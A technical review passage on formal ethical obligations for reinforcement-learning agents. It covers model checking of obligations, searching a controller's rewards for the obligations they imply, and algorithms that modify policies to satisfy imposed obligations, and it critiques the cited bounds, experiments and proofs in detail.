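V ≥ V* − 2(Ld + Qε) / (1 − γ), with ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2k).

Here V* is the best possible value, L measures how sharply values change between similar states, d is the largest average distance to the k neighbors, Q is the largest action value in the model, and M is the number of different sets of neighbors that can occur. For k = 5 and 95% confidence, ε is at least 0.6, even if M is 1. With γ = 0.9, the theorem then allows a loss of more than 12 times Q, so the guarantee rules nothing out if rewards are never negative. The experiments are better evidence that the method works than the theorem is.

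Even a useful version of this bound wouldn't show that an obligation in the model also holds for the real cart. The bound concerns expected reward, and policies with the same expected reward can differ in their risk of an accident, as in the example of the robot with tied policies. The cartpole test therefore shows that the program can handle a model of this size, but not that a real cart has the same obligations.

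### Current tools

Storm 1.11.0, released in September 2025, supports discounted properties of MDPs. The model checkers that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered in 2024 did not, so their program had to run value iteration separately. A new version could use Storm for both steps, though it would still have to keep track of ties.

Other recent work deals with uncertain probabilities by using interval MDPs, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single number. PRISM has supported these models since version 4.8 in 2023. Storm 1.12.0 added verification of interval Markov chains in March 2026, and Storm 1.13.0 added bounded model checking for interval chains and MDPs in May. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, 2026) also presents support for MDPs in which the agent can't see the full state.

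These features apply to temporal formulas, and extending them to obligations takes more than finding the worst case. Suppose the robot's direct route succeeds with a probability p between 0.85 and 0.95. If p is below 0.9, the aisle is the better route and the robot is certain to reach the shelf, so the obligation holds. It also holds if p is 0.95, because the direct route is then better and just meets the bound of 0.95. But if p is 0.92, the direct route is better and misses the bound, so the obligation fails. A checker that tried only the two ends of the range would wrongly report that the obligation holds throughout.

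Shrestha and colleagues ran value iteration on graphics processors for models with millions of states. Their work covers the planning step of an obligation check but not the model checking. Baier and colleagues mention models of about 100,000 states for the harder task of finding all values of two to four unknown parameters for which a temporal property holds.

Memory sets a rough limit on the size of model a program can check if it stores every transition. At 12 bytes per transition, the cartpole model needs about 36 megabytes, and a similar model with 16 million states would need about 12 gigabytes. The number of variables matters more than the amount of memory, because each added variable multiplies the number of states. Dividing each of cartpole's four variables into 15 ranges gives 50,625 states, but doing the same for a machine with eight variables gives about 2.6 billion.

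### Neural policies

In the abstract of *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe DAC-MDPs as accurate abstractions of neural policies. This is too strong as a general claim because, in the method of Shrestha and colleagues, a neural network can supply the measure of similarity between states, but the actions come from value iteration on the finite model. Checking the optimal policy in that model therefore does not check the network's own decisions.

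If the MDP is finite, a program can check the network's decisions by running the network in each state, keeping only the action it selects and passing the resulting Markov chain to Storm. For the cartpole model, this would take at most 50,000 runs of the network. The result shows whether the network meets an obligation, but finding out whether the agent has that obligation still requires the optimal policies.

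A real cart can also be in states the finite model doesn't contain. In those states, Shrestha and colleagues choose actions by looking up similar recorded states, and they often use more of these neighbors than they used to build the model. The policy that runs on the cart can therefore differ from the one the model checker examined.

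## How can obligations be extracted from a controller, and are they ethical duties?

A model checker tests only formulas that somebody has already thought of. The designer of a nurse robot may check that it ought to help patients, but may not think to check whether it also ought to speed away afterwards. In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore presented a program that starts from a model with rewards and searches for formulas that express what those rewards commit the agent to.

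The motivating example is a self-driving car that has permission to put other people at risk to reduce the risk to its passengers. Without knowing about this permission, other drivers can't judge whether it is safe to drive near the car, and its designers can't decide whether they want the car to have it. A designer might notice such a permission in a tiny model by reading the rewards and probabilities, but this isn't feasible in a large one.

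### Learning what interests a designer

The simplest method would be to list every obligation up to a certain length. But even a low limit can produce more than 100,000 formulas, and a designer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 278 hours. Most of the formulas would also be useless, such as an obligation to start in the starting state.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead ask the designer to score a small number of formulas from 0 to 100 for how interesting they are. The program learns from these scores by Bayesian optimization, a method for finding high values of a function that is expensive to evaluate. Here the expensive part is asking a person. The search has four steps:

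1. The program generates random formulas, and the model checker rejects any that are not obligations of the agent. The designer scores the rest.
2. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model, learns from the scores. It predicts the score of any new formula and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It treats formulas as strings of symbols and expects similar strings to have similar scores.
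3. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines formulas over many generations, looks for formulas with a high expected improvement on the best score so far.
4. The model checker again rejects formulas that are not obligations. The designer scores the most promising one left, and the program returns to step 2.

Expected improvement rewards uncertainty as well as high predictions. Suppose the best score so far is 70. A formula certain to score 72 has an expected improvement of 2. One equally likely to score 50 or 90 has an expected improvement of 10, because it has an even chance of beating the best score by 20, and a lower score counts as zero improvement. The program would show the designer the second formula.

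The genetic algorithm returns a final set of formulas after a fixed number of rounds. Early generations may contain formulas that have high predicted scores but are not obligations, while later generations increasingly favor obligations. The final set includes only formulas that the model checker has confirmed as obligations, so a poor model of the designer's interests can make the set uninteresting but not incorrect.

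The method is less suited to finding unexpected obligations. If a designer gives high scores to formulas about the goal, the search will mostly return more of them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas noticed that the search sometimes got stuck on one statement and missed others that might have been just as interesting. An unwanted side effect could easily stay hidden if it never appears among the early formulas.

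### The cliff-world pilot

They tested the program on "cliff-world", a small grid:

| cliff (0) | cliff (0) | cliff (0) | cliff (0) | cliff (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| start (10) | wall | 12 | wall | goal (14) |
| 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |

The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the others with probability 0.1. If a move is blocked, the agent stays where it is. It can't return to the start after leaving, and once it reaches the goal or the cliff, it stays there.

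Four graduate students in computer science, all familiar with formal logic and Markov decision processes (MDPs), acted as evaluators. They were to imagine that they had trained the agent to avoid obstacles and reach the goal, and to judge whether its obligations matched their expectations. Each student scored 10 random obligations and then one new formula in each of 20 rounds. Finally, each scored a mix of 10 optimized and 10 random formulas, all of them obligations the agent has, for a total of 50 scores per student.

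The optimized formulas were far more interesting to the students. They made up 95% of the top quarter of each student's ratings on average, which is 19 of 20 formulas. The results for the final mixture were:

| | Optimized | Random | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66.4 | 12.5 | 39.4 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 20.9 | 22.0 | 34.5 |
| Typical prediction error | 23.8 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual scores | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

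Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take the overall correlation of 0.77 as a sign that future optimized formulas will also be interesting. But nearly all of it could come from the gap between the two groups. A predictor that scored every optimized formula 66.4 and every random one 12.5 would have a correlation of about 0.78, although it couldn't rank any two formulas within a group.

Among the optimized formulas, the program's predictions were almost unrelated to the scores of three of the four students, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.11. The correlation for the fourth student was 0.45. Guessing the average score of 66.4 every time would have given a smaller typical error, 20.9 instead of 23.8, though nobody could have known that average in advance. The correlations are low partly because the program selected these formulas for their high predicted scores, which left less variation to predict.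 Still, a designer would do better to read all ten formulas than to trust the program's ranking and read only the first two.

Four students are too few to estimate how well the method would work for other people, and random obligations are a weak baseline because most of them are trivial. A fairer comparison would first remove the trivial ones or include formulas the students wrote themselves. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also acknowledge that cliff-world has no ethical content. The pilot tested whether the program can learn what interests someone, but not whether it can find ethically important obligations.

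### Obligations that hold whatever the agent does

One of the random formulas in the pilot was

⊗[α cstit: ¬P≥0.8(13 U 0)].

One obligation is that the agent ought to ensure it is less than 80% likely to stay in state 13 until it reaches the cliff. State 13 is a wall that the agent can never enter, so this probability is zero whatever it does. Most of the random formulas were also true whatever the agent did. They count as obligations because an optimal action guarantees everything that is inevitable.

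Optimized formulas can have the same defect. One that interested an evaluator was

⊗[α cstit: ¬P≤0.6(◇14)].

This obligation is much weaker than a duty to reach the goal with probability above 0.6. The program fixes only the first action, so "not at most 0.6" means only that some policy for the remaining moves would reach the goal with probability above 0.6. An agent that steps off the cliff at its second move has still met the obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that it can be met whatever the agent does first.

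A second optimized formula was more informative:

⊗[α cstit: P≥0.6(◇15)].

State 15 is directly below the start. Moving down reaches it at once with probability 0.7, while no other first move guarantees even a 0.3 chance of ever reaching it. The agent can therefore have this obligation only if moving down is its sole optimal first move. The upper and lower routes to the goal are equally short, so the formula shows that the rewards favor the route away from the cliff.

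Defining "ought" with dstit instead of cstit would remove the first two formulas and keep the third, because dstit requires that the content could have been false. Van Berkel and Lyon define a similar "deliberative ought", which holds when an agent ought to ensure A and A is not already settled. The program could apply this test by checking every available first action, not just the optimal ones, and dropping a formula if all of them guarantee it. In cliff-world that takes at most four checks per formula.

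Comparing first actions would discard the goal formula, but the evaluators presumably wanted a stronger version of it. Strategic obligations offer a better test. In the Markov chain of an optimal policy, "not at most 0.6" means "more than 0.6". The obligation is also no longer trivial, because a policy of walking off the cliff would violate it. The program would keep a formula if every optimal policy satisfies it and at least one other policy doesn't.

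A deliberative list of obligations leaves out everything inevitable, so if every policy harms somebody, the list would omit that harm. A designer would still want to see it, perhaps in a separate list of things the agent can't avoid.

### Ross's paradox

Even without the inevitable formulas, there would be a great many obligations, because each one implies others. In the legal philosopher Alf Ross's classic example, if someone ought to mail a letter, then in Standard Deontic Logic they ought to mail it or burn it. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) explains that this follows from two basic rules of that logic: every logical truth is obligatory, and if an implication and its first half are both obligatory, so is its second half. The first rule applies here because "If the letter is mailed, it is mailed or burned" is a logical truth.

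In expected act utilitarianism (EAU), too, an obligation to ensure A implies an obligation to ensure "A or B", for any B.

In cliff-world, an agent that ought to have at least a 0.6 chance of reaching state 15 also ought to have at least a 0.6 chance of reaching "state 15 or state 19". The agent can occupy 13 states besides 15, and each can be added or left out, so this obligation produces 8,192 formulas. Half of them include the start state, so they are true immediately. Lowering the bound from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.4 produces thousands more.

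One of these formulas is an obligation to ensure, with probability at least 0.6, that the agent reaches state 15 or falls off the cliff. The deliberative test doesn't remove it because its content isn't inevitable. An agent that moves up first and then heads for the goal can reduce the probability that either happens to about 0.46.

The weaker obligation does no harm if a reader knows all the obligations, because the stronger one still applies. Someone who burns the letter meets the obligation to mail or burn it but violates the obligation to mail it. This common defense works less well for a program that displays ten formulas out of thousands. A designer who sees only the formula about state 15 or the cliff could reasonably conclude that the cliff is an acceptable way to comply.

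The program could reduce this risk by strengthening each formula before displaying it. For an "or", it would delete one of the alternatives and check whether the agent still has the obligation. For a probability, it would look for the tightest bound that still holds. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest pursuing tighter bounds because their search was bad at finding them. In their example, an obligation with a bound of 0.9 is more interesting than the same obligation with a bound of 0.3.

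### Side effects as obligations

A more serious objection concerns obligations that are neither trivial nor redundant. Suppose a hospital robot earns a reward of 10 for delivering medicine, with a discount factor of 0.9. It can go through a ward, which takes three steps and wakes the patients, or along a service corridor, which takes four steps and disturbs nobody. The ward route is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 and the corridor route 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. The robot therefore ought to go through the ward, and it also ought to ensure that it wakes the patients.

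Nobody assigned a positive value to waking the patients, and the robot gains nothing from it. If they all wore earplugs, the robot would take the same route without waking them. But the definition of ⊗ requires only that optimal behavior guarantees a result, so it does not distinguish between goals, means and side effects. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that an agent with an obligation is "seeking" to bring about its content, but their check does not show that.

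Their general reply is that EAU is ethically neutral. The choice of rewards already contains ethical and social values, and the logic makes those values explicit so that people can examine them. In the hospital example, the obligation to wake the patients shows the designer that, under the chosen rewards, a night's sleep is worth less than one step of delay. A penalty for waking the patients would change the robot's route if its discounted value exceeded 0.73.

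This is a good defense of EAU as a way of inspecting rewards, but it doesn't show that the results are ethical duties. Neufeld describes deontic logic's distinction between issuing a norm and reporting that one exists. "Be quiet on the ward" issues a norm and is neither true nor false, while "the hospital requires quiet on the ward" reports one and can be false. The formulas that the program finds are reports of which behavior the rewards favor, and they don't establish whether anyone should want that behavior.

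Shea-Blymyer observes in the 2021 survey that norms usually come from outside the agent that has to follow them, and that people expect a penalty for breaking them. An obligation derived from an agent's own rewards has neither feature, although the survey also allows for norms that arise from the agent itself. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also consider obligations that designers impose on a policy from outside its reward.

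### Moral dilemmas

EAU is also less neutral than the reply suggests, because every ethical view has to fit its definition of "ought". Suppose two patients fall at the same moment and the robot can reach only one. If helping either patient is worth 10, the robot ought to help one or the other. If helping the first is worth 10.01 instead, the robot ought to help the first and also ought to ensure that it doesn't help the second.

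Many people would say that the robot has a duty to both patients and that it owes the second something, perhaps an apology or a call for help. EAU can't represent this as a conflict, because it never gives an agent contradictory obligations. A designer can add a reward for apologizing, but then the reward would explain the apology, rather than an unmet duty.

Shea-Blymyer considers two ways of adding dilemmas to dominance act utilitarianism (DAU) and finds problems with both. The first is to give one obligation more weight than the other, but DAU already ranks outcomes, so this would only restate the dilemma. The second is to adopt a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, which would mean giving up some widely accepted principles.

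Excluding dilemmas helps engineers because the robot always gets consistent instructions. But it also means that a program searching for obligations will never report a conflict between two of a designer's values, because the rewards already determine which value takes priority, possibly by a margin of 0.01 that nobody thought about.

### Obligations without utilities

Some of these problems seem to come from using numbers. Van Berkel and Lyon point out that moral problems are often hard to quantify, and they offer models without numbers, which mark some choices as ideal but don't specify what makes them so. A hospital could mark the service corridor as ideal because its code of conduct requires quiet at night, without deciding how many steps of delay a night's sleep is worth.

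This changes where obligations come from, but the earlier problems remain. The laws are the same with or without utilities, so whatever is inevitable is still obligatory, Ross's paradox still arises, and dilemmas are still impossible. Side effects are also obligatory. If the corridor is the only ideal choice and using it wears out the floor, the robot ought to wear out the floor. These problems come from defining obligation as whatever all the best choices have in common, however the best choices are selected.

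Someone also has to select them, which for the cartpole model, with 50,000 states and 15 actions in each, would mean classifying 750,000 choices. The main practical reason for using a reward function is that it does this automatically.

Van Berkel and Lyon also identify a problem with giving whole histories only the values 0 and 1. A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where designers often reward only success. Suppose the robot gets 1 for delivering the medicine by noon and 0 otherwise. Once it can no longer arrive by noon, every remaining history is worth 0, so every action is optimal and the robot ought to ensure only what is inevitable. It has no obligation to deliver the medicine late rather than never, or to warn the nurse.

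An obligation that applies after a violation can exist only if some of the remaining histories are better than others. The designer could give late delivery a value of 0.5, for example. If a search for obligations suddenly finds few nontrivial formulas after a failure, that suggests the rewards don't cover what should happen next.

### What a single reward leaves out

Neufeld finds several weaknesses in earlier attempts to produce ethical behavior through rewards. Designers have to decide which actions in which states to penalize, so they must already know what complies with the norms. They also have to choose the size of each penalty, often without a principle for doing so. If the agent then misbehaves, designers can learn little about what went wrong from the values it has learned for actions.

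Learning the rewards from human behavior avoids some of this work, but there may be no way to verify that the people in the examples behaved ethically. Neufeld also cites evidence that people hold machines and humans to different standards.

Extracting obligations makes a controller less opaque, since a formula about waking patients is easier to understand than a table of action values. But it doesn't recover the reasons behind a norm. Neufeld gives the example of a traffic code that forbids cars from proceeding at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. The code also needs definitions, such as that turning right counts as proceeding and that coming within a meter of another object counts as unsafe. A designer might build rewards that reproduce the right behavior at every junction, but the rewards would not show that one rule is an exception to another.

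The permission to turn right on red also causes a problem for EAU. If turning saves time and nothing else matters, it is the only optimal action, so the car ought to turn. A cautious car that waits for green violates this obligation, although the traffic code allows it to wait. In EAU, an agent has a free choice between two actions only if they are equally good and no other action is better. Ordinary norms also permit many actions that are not the best available.

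Makarova and Abbas also side with critics of the "reward hypothesis", the assumption that rewards can encode any desirable behavior. If some values can't be expressed as rewards, inspecting the rewards won't reveal them.

Neufeld instead writes the norms in a defeasible deontic logic, in which exceptions can override general rules. In one version, described in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the agent learns two numbers for each action, the expected reward and the expected violations of the norms, and gives priority to avoiding violations. Given a norm against waking patients, the hospital robot would take the corridor no matter how much time the ward route saved. A violation can then be traced to a particular norm, which isn't possible when reward and violations are combined into one number.

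Neufeld doesn't claim that this makes an agent ethical. The method treats ethical, legal and social norms alike, and its results are only as good as the norms someone supplies.

### When the trained policy is not optimal

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present their program as a way to find out which ethical guidelines an agent has learned. But the program checks only optimal behavior, and a controller trained on the same rewards may behave differently.

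Suppose the hospital adds a penalty of 2 for waking the patients, which the robot incurs at its first step on the ward route. That route is now worth 7.29 − 0.9 × 2 = 5.49, less than the corridor's 6.56, so the program reports that the robot ought to let the patients sleep. But if the corridor door was often stuck during training, the robot may have stopped trying it and learned to go through the ward. It would then wake the patients every night, even though every obligation the program reports is correct.

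A designer could run the same search on the Markov chain induced by the trained policy and compare the two sets of results to tell whether a fault lies in the training or the rewards. If "the robot lets the patients sleep" were an obligation but false of the trained robot, that would suggest the training had failed. If the robot met all its obligations and still woke the patients, the rewards would be at fault.

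## How can a policy be changed to satisfy an obligation?

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the drone flying to the hospital earns 10 points for each step it spends there and loses 1 for each step anywhere else. The policy with the highest expected reward takes the shortest route, which nearly always crosses the children's playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas keep the rewards and change the policy, rather than adjusting the rewards until the best route happens to avoid the playground.

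The task is to find the best policy for the mission among those whose Markov chain satisfies the obligation's content φ:

maximize V_π(s₀) over all policies π whose Markov chain satisfies φ at s₀.

Here s₀ is the initial state and V_π(s₀) is the expected discounted reward from s₀ under π. Makarova and Abbas call a policy "feasible" if its chain satisfies φ.

The problem resembles a constrained MDP, in which an agent maximizes one discounted reward while keeping a discounted cost below a limit. But discounting gives late harm little weight. If entering the playground has a cost of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a drone that is certain to enter at step 14 has a discounted cost of only 0.9^14, or about 0.23, and stays within a limit of 0.25. If the cost were undiscounted and applied only to the first entry, its expected value would equal the probability of entering. The problem is therefore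 distinctive because it combines an undiscounted probability with a discounted reward. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) addresses a similar combination, with constraints in linear temporal logic (LTL).

### Following a gradient

The 2024 method works with policies that choose at random, because their action probabilities can change by small amounts. The drone can be in 16 cells where it still has to choose among four directions, which gives 64 probabilities to adjust. For each one, the program computes how quickly the expected reward changes (the utility gradient) and how quickly the chance of avoiding the playground changes (the probability gradient). Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried three ways of using this information:

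- Line search mixes the safest policy with the best-paid one, in 100 steps from one to the other, and keeps the best-paid mixture that satisfies the bound.
- The average method moves along the average of the two gradients.
- The alternating method follows the probability gradient while the policy is below the bound and the utility gradient while it is above.

With a bound of 0.75, the results were roughly as follows:

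| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best for reward alone | near 0 | 142 |
| Line search | near 1 | about 110 |
| Average gradient | near 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating gradient | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

Line search found no mixture that met the bound and had higher utility than the safest policy. As the mixture moved from the safest policy towards the highest-utility policy, utility fell for the first 40 steps and then rose, but by about step 50 the mixture no longer met the bound.

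Mixing two policies can produce one that is much slower than either. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor, with an exit five steps away at each end. It gets out in five steps if it always goes left or always goes right. If it chooses left or right with equal probability at every step, it wanders back and forth and needs 25 steps on average.

The average method overshoots the bound, giving up utility for more safety than the bound requires. In other cases it could fall short, because it doesn't take the bound into account. The method also depends on the units of reward, because multiplying every reward by 10 gives the utility gradient ten times as much weight without changing which policies are best.

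The alternating method does better because it stops optimizing for safety once the drone is safe enough. It also computes only one gradient per update. However, its policy keeps switching between meeting and violating the bound, so a designer should save the best policy that met the bound rather than the last one.

The improvement from 110 to almost 120 is less impressive because a simpler method does nearly as well. The drone could toss a weighted coin once before takeoff, then follow the safest policy with probability 0.75 and the policy with the highest expected utility otherwise. The safest policy avoids the playground with probability 0.998, so the drone would just meet the bound, and its expected utility would be about 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 142 = 118. As with any random policy, the moral drawback is that the drone sometimes knowingly takes the dangerous route.

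Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also varied the size of the updates and the number of probabilities adjusted at a time. When they adjusted only one, the drone still flew over the playground. When they adjusted 16 or more, every run met the bound, but final utilities ranged from 107 to 119. With the main experiment's settings, this second test gave a utility of 114, whereas the main experiment reported almost 120. The runs may have stopped at different points in their oscillation, but the difference is more than half the reported advantage over the other methods.

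### "If it crosses the playground, it visits the checkpoint"

The researchers also tried a more complicated obligation. The drone may fly over the playground if it visits a checkpoint, where staff inspect its cargo. They wrote the content as

P≥0.75(◇playground) ⟹ P≥0.9(◇checkpoint).

An implication is true if its first half is false or its second half is true. The program can therefore look for one policy that avoids the playground and another that visits the checkpoint, and keep the one with the higher utility. The first had a utility just below 120 and the second less than 40, so the program kept the first.

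The first half of the formula is false whenever the probability of entering the playground is below 0.75, so a policy that avoids the playground with probability 0.26 already satisfies the whole formula. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reused the policy from the earlier experiment, which avoids the playground with probability 0.75. That policy satisfies the formula, but one with a higher reward may also satisfy it.

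The formula also doesn't require the inspection to come first. A drone could cross the playground and visit the checkpoint afterwards. The following content is closer to the stated rule:

P≤0.25(¬checkpoint U playground).

It limits the chance of reaching the playground without an earlier inspection to 0.25.

The checkpoint policy did badly because the drone's choice depends only on its current cell, so it can't avoid the northern route before the inspection and take it afterwards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that a drone able to do this would do better by visiting the checkpoint. A designer could allow this by adding "already inspected" to the MDP's state, which could up to double the number of states.

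### Exploring behind a shield

So far the program has known the rewards. In another experiment, the agent had to discover them in 24 randomly generated grids of 12 by 12 cells. Each grid had 10 blocked cells, 10 pits worth −10, 10 coins worth 5 and a goal worth 10. The agent's obligation was to avoid all coins with probability above 0.75, which conflicts with its reward. It began with a random policy and a guess at the rewards, explored for up to 100 steps per run, and updated its policy after each run.

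To keep the agent safe while it explored, the researchers added a shield, a program that blocks actions that would violate the obligation's content. As Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni explain in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield uses a simplified model to compute how likely each action is to lead to a violation. It then either offers the agent only the safe actions or replaces a dangerous action after the agent chooses it.

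When the agent followed only the utility gradient with the shield in place, its average reward was close to zero, a reasonable result in these grids. But without the shield, its policy would have avoided the coins with an average probability below 0.2. For example, if the policy steps right onto a coin and the shield always changes this to a step up, the agent never experiences a violation. Nothing in its training then discourages the step right, so it steps onto the coin once the shield is removed.

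The alternating method trains the policy itself to avoid the coins. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that a designer could then remove the shield and save computation, but their results don't quite support this. They give the bound as 0.75 in the text, where they say the agent approaches it, and as 0.70 in the graph's caption, where they say the average levels out below it. Both the conference paper and the preprint contain this mismatch. Whichever number is right, the average policy falls short of the obligation after 500 rounds. It is far safer than the policy trained without the probability gradient, but on this evidence the shield should stay on, at least in the grids where the final policy misses the bound.

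### Changing one action at a time

Makarova and Abbas's 2025 algorithm uses deterministic policies and changes them one state at a time. It is a version of policy improvement, a standard method that replaces an action whenever another has a higher value. The new part is a test meant to protect the obligation. For content of the form "with probability at least λ, Φ holds until Ψ", the algorithm works as follows:

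1. It finds a first feasible policy by maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula.
2. For every state s, it computes the value V(s) and the probability x(s) of satisfying the formula from there, both under the current policy.
3. In the state it is visiting, it computes for each action a the probability of success if the agent takes a once and then returns to the current policy: Y(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, t) × x(t), where T(s, a, t) is the probability that a leads from s to t.
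4. It keeps the actions for which Y(s, a) is at least λ. If no policy can satisfy the formula from s, it keeps all of them.
5. From these it takes the action with the highest value and adopts it if it improves on the current one.

The algorithm moves on to the next state and stops when a full pass changes nothing.

The first test used an MDP with four states, with rewards of 5, 10, 7 and 3. The agent had to reach s₃ with probability at least 0.4. Two changes of action were enough:

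| Policy | V(s₀) | Chance of reaching s₃ from s₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 69.98 | 0.44 |
| After a new action in s₁ | 70.39 | 0.44 |
| After a new action in s₂ | 71.05 | 1.00 |

A search through all policies confirmed that 71.05 is the best possible value. However, the constraint did not affect the final answer. Under the last policy, every state reaches s₃ with probability 1, so every action passes the test in step 4. The algorithm stopped because no action would raise the value, so the policy is also the best one without the obligation.

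The second formula required the agent to reach s₂ without first visiting s₃, with probability at least 0.56. The best policy that satisfies this obligation has a value of 69.98, about 1.07 less than the best policy without it. The algorithm also found this policy, in eight steps.

### Can an update break the obligation?

Makarova and Abbas state as a theorem that, without random exploration, their algorithm ends with a feasible policy that is a local optimum. They begin the proof by claiming that every update keeps the policy feasible, because the test admits only actions with a high enough probability of success. However, the test uses the probability of success from the state where the action changes, while feasibility depends on the probability from the initial state.

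A change that meets the required probability from one state can still violate the obligation from the start. Suppose the obligation requires at least a 0.5 chance of reaching the goal from the start. An agent moves from the start to s₁ with probability 0.5 and otherwise falls into a dead end. In s₁ it takes a safe action that always reaches the goal, so its overall chance of success is 0.5. Now suppose s₁ also has an action with a higher reward that reaches the goal half the time. The algorithm adopts this action because its chance of success from s₁ is 0.5. The chance of success from the start then drops to 0.25, and the policy no longer satisfies the obligation.

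The test has a second gap, which appears even if the agent has a choice only in the initial state. Suppose the car behind the truck is again obliged to reach clear road eventually with probability at least 0.8, but each step behind the truck now earns 3, perhaps because driving in its slipstream saves fuel. A car that always tries to pass is certain to reach clear road eventually, and its value is 21.2. The algorithm then tests waiting, which leads back to the same state. The current policy still succeeds from there with probability 1, so waiting passes the test with a score of 1. Waiting once and then passing is worth 22.1, so the algorithm adopts waiting.

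But the change applies to every visit, so the car now waits forever and its chance of reaching clear road is zero. Trying to pass would satisfy the test again, but the algorithm doesn't switch back because it accepts only changes that raise the car's value, and this one would lower it.

The appendices of the June 2025 version don't fill these gaps. They explain how to find the states where success is certain or impossible, how the MDP relates to a stit model, and which updates the program made. The gaps affect the experiments less, because Makarova and Abbas separately checked whether each final policy satisfied its formula.

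A simple repair is to make the change provisionally, recompute the probability from the initial state, and undo the change if the result is below λ. This preserves feasibility by definition. The algorithm still terminates because there are finitely many deterministic policies, and it never returns to one because each update raises the value of some state and lowers none. Each proposed change requires solving an extra system of equations.

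A state-by-state test can also work if it keeps track of the risk already taken. In the first example, the obligation allows a failure probability of 0.5 at the start, and the dead end accounts for all of it, so the agent has to take the safe action in s₁. Ohlmann and colleagues use local conditions of this general kind on an MDP with extra information in each state. In the 2026 version of their paper, they prove that their algorithm for finding a policy is sound and complete.

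### Missing the best policy

The test can be too strict as well as too lenient, and Makarova and Abbas's second MDP shows this. It describes a robot on a grid with six cells. The following model, with a discount factor of 0.9, fits the optimal values they report:

| Cell | Reward | Actions and results |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ (start) | 1 | east: s₁ (0.6) or s₀ (0.4); south: s₃ (0.8), s₁ (0.1) or s₄ (0.1) |
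| s₁ (hazard) | 2 | east: s₂; south: s₂ (0.5) or s₄ (0.5) |
| s₂ | 3 | stays there |
| s₃ | 20 | stays there |
| s₄ | 0 | east: s₅; west: s₃ (0.6) or s₄ (0.4) |
| s₅ | 0 | north: s₂ (0.9) or s₅ (0.1); west: s₄ |

The robot first had to reach s₂ with probability at least 0.3. The best compliant policy goes east, then south from s₁, then west from s₄. It reaches s₂ half the time and the high-reward s₃ otherwise, for a value of 78.71. Without exploration, the program stopped at a policy that goes east twice and stays in s₂. That policy's value is 26.03, about a third of the best.

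Makarova and Abbas attribute this to the usual limits of local search. But two ordinary improvements would have led from that policy to the best one. The first is to go west from s₄, which raises the value of s₄ from 24 to 169. The robot never visits s₄ under the current policy, so its chance of reaching s₂ from the start stays at 1. The second is to go south from s₁ instead of east, which becomes the better choice once s₄ has its higher value. This lowers the chance to 0.5, which is still enough to satisfy the obligation at the start. A program that checked the obligation only there would have accepted both changes.

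The reported run never makes the first one. A program that required a 0.3 chance of reaching s₂ from s₄ itself would rule it out, because a robot that keeps going west from s₄ ends up in s₃. But the obligation doesn't specify what the robot must achieve from s₄.

To escape such policies, Makarova and Abbas let the algorithm choose a random permitted action with probability ε and adopt it even if it is worse. They ran it 100 times for each value of ε. For the formula above, values between 0.1 and 0.4 worked best, because lower values left more runs stuck and higher values often prevented the policy from settling.

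The results were worse for the second formula, which required a probability of at least 0.85 that the robot would reach a goal cell (s₂ or s₃) without entering the hazard. The algorithm did best with ε = 0.4, when it found the global optimum in 42 of 100 runs.

This success rate is low for such a small problem. The robot chooses between two actions in each of four cells, so there are only 16 deterministic policies. Six of them satisfy the formula, and two of those six are optimal, because the action chosen for a cell the robot never reaches makes no difference. Picking a compliant policy at random would therefore find an optimal one a third of the time.

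Exploration may cause many of the failures, because the algorithm stops as soon as a full pass changes nothing. With ε = 0.4 and two permitted actions, a visit leaves a worse action in place with probability 0.2, so a run can end on a policy that further passes would have improved. Without exploration, the printed algorithm reaches the best value, 168.42, when worked through by hand from the starting policy in the appendix. Makarova and Abbas report that their greedy run stopped at a local optimum but don't give its value.

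All these runs took less than a fifth of a second. They show that the algorithm can be implemented, but on models this small, trying every policy is easy and guarantees finding the best one. A useful test would need a model with too many policies to try, and another way to bound the best value.

### An obligation that the reward does not support

Changing a policy to satisfy an obligation creates a conceptual problem for expected act utilitarianism (EAU). In EAU, an agent ought to ensure what its optimal policies guarantee. If the drone's optimal policy already avoided the playground, it would not need changing. Because it doesn't, the formula "the drone ought to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75" is false. Under the mission reward, the drone even has a strategic obligation to enter the playground with high probability.

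The formula is still false after the change because the 2024 method doesn't change the rewards, so the same policies remain optimal and the same obligations follow. The altered drone satisfies the content of the imposed obligation, but in EAU it doesn't have that obligation, and it violates the one it does have.

Makarova and Abbas answer that the imposed obligation follows from the second, unwritten "deontic" reward, not from the mission reward. Their algorithm uses only the formula, so it never computes the deontic reward.

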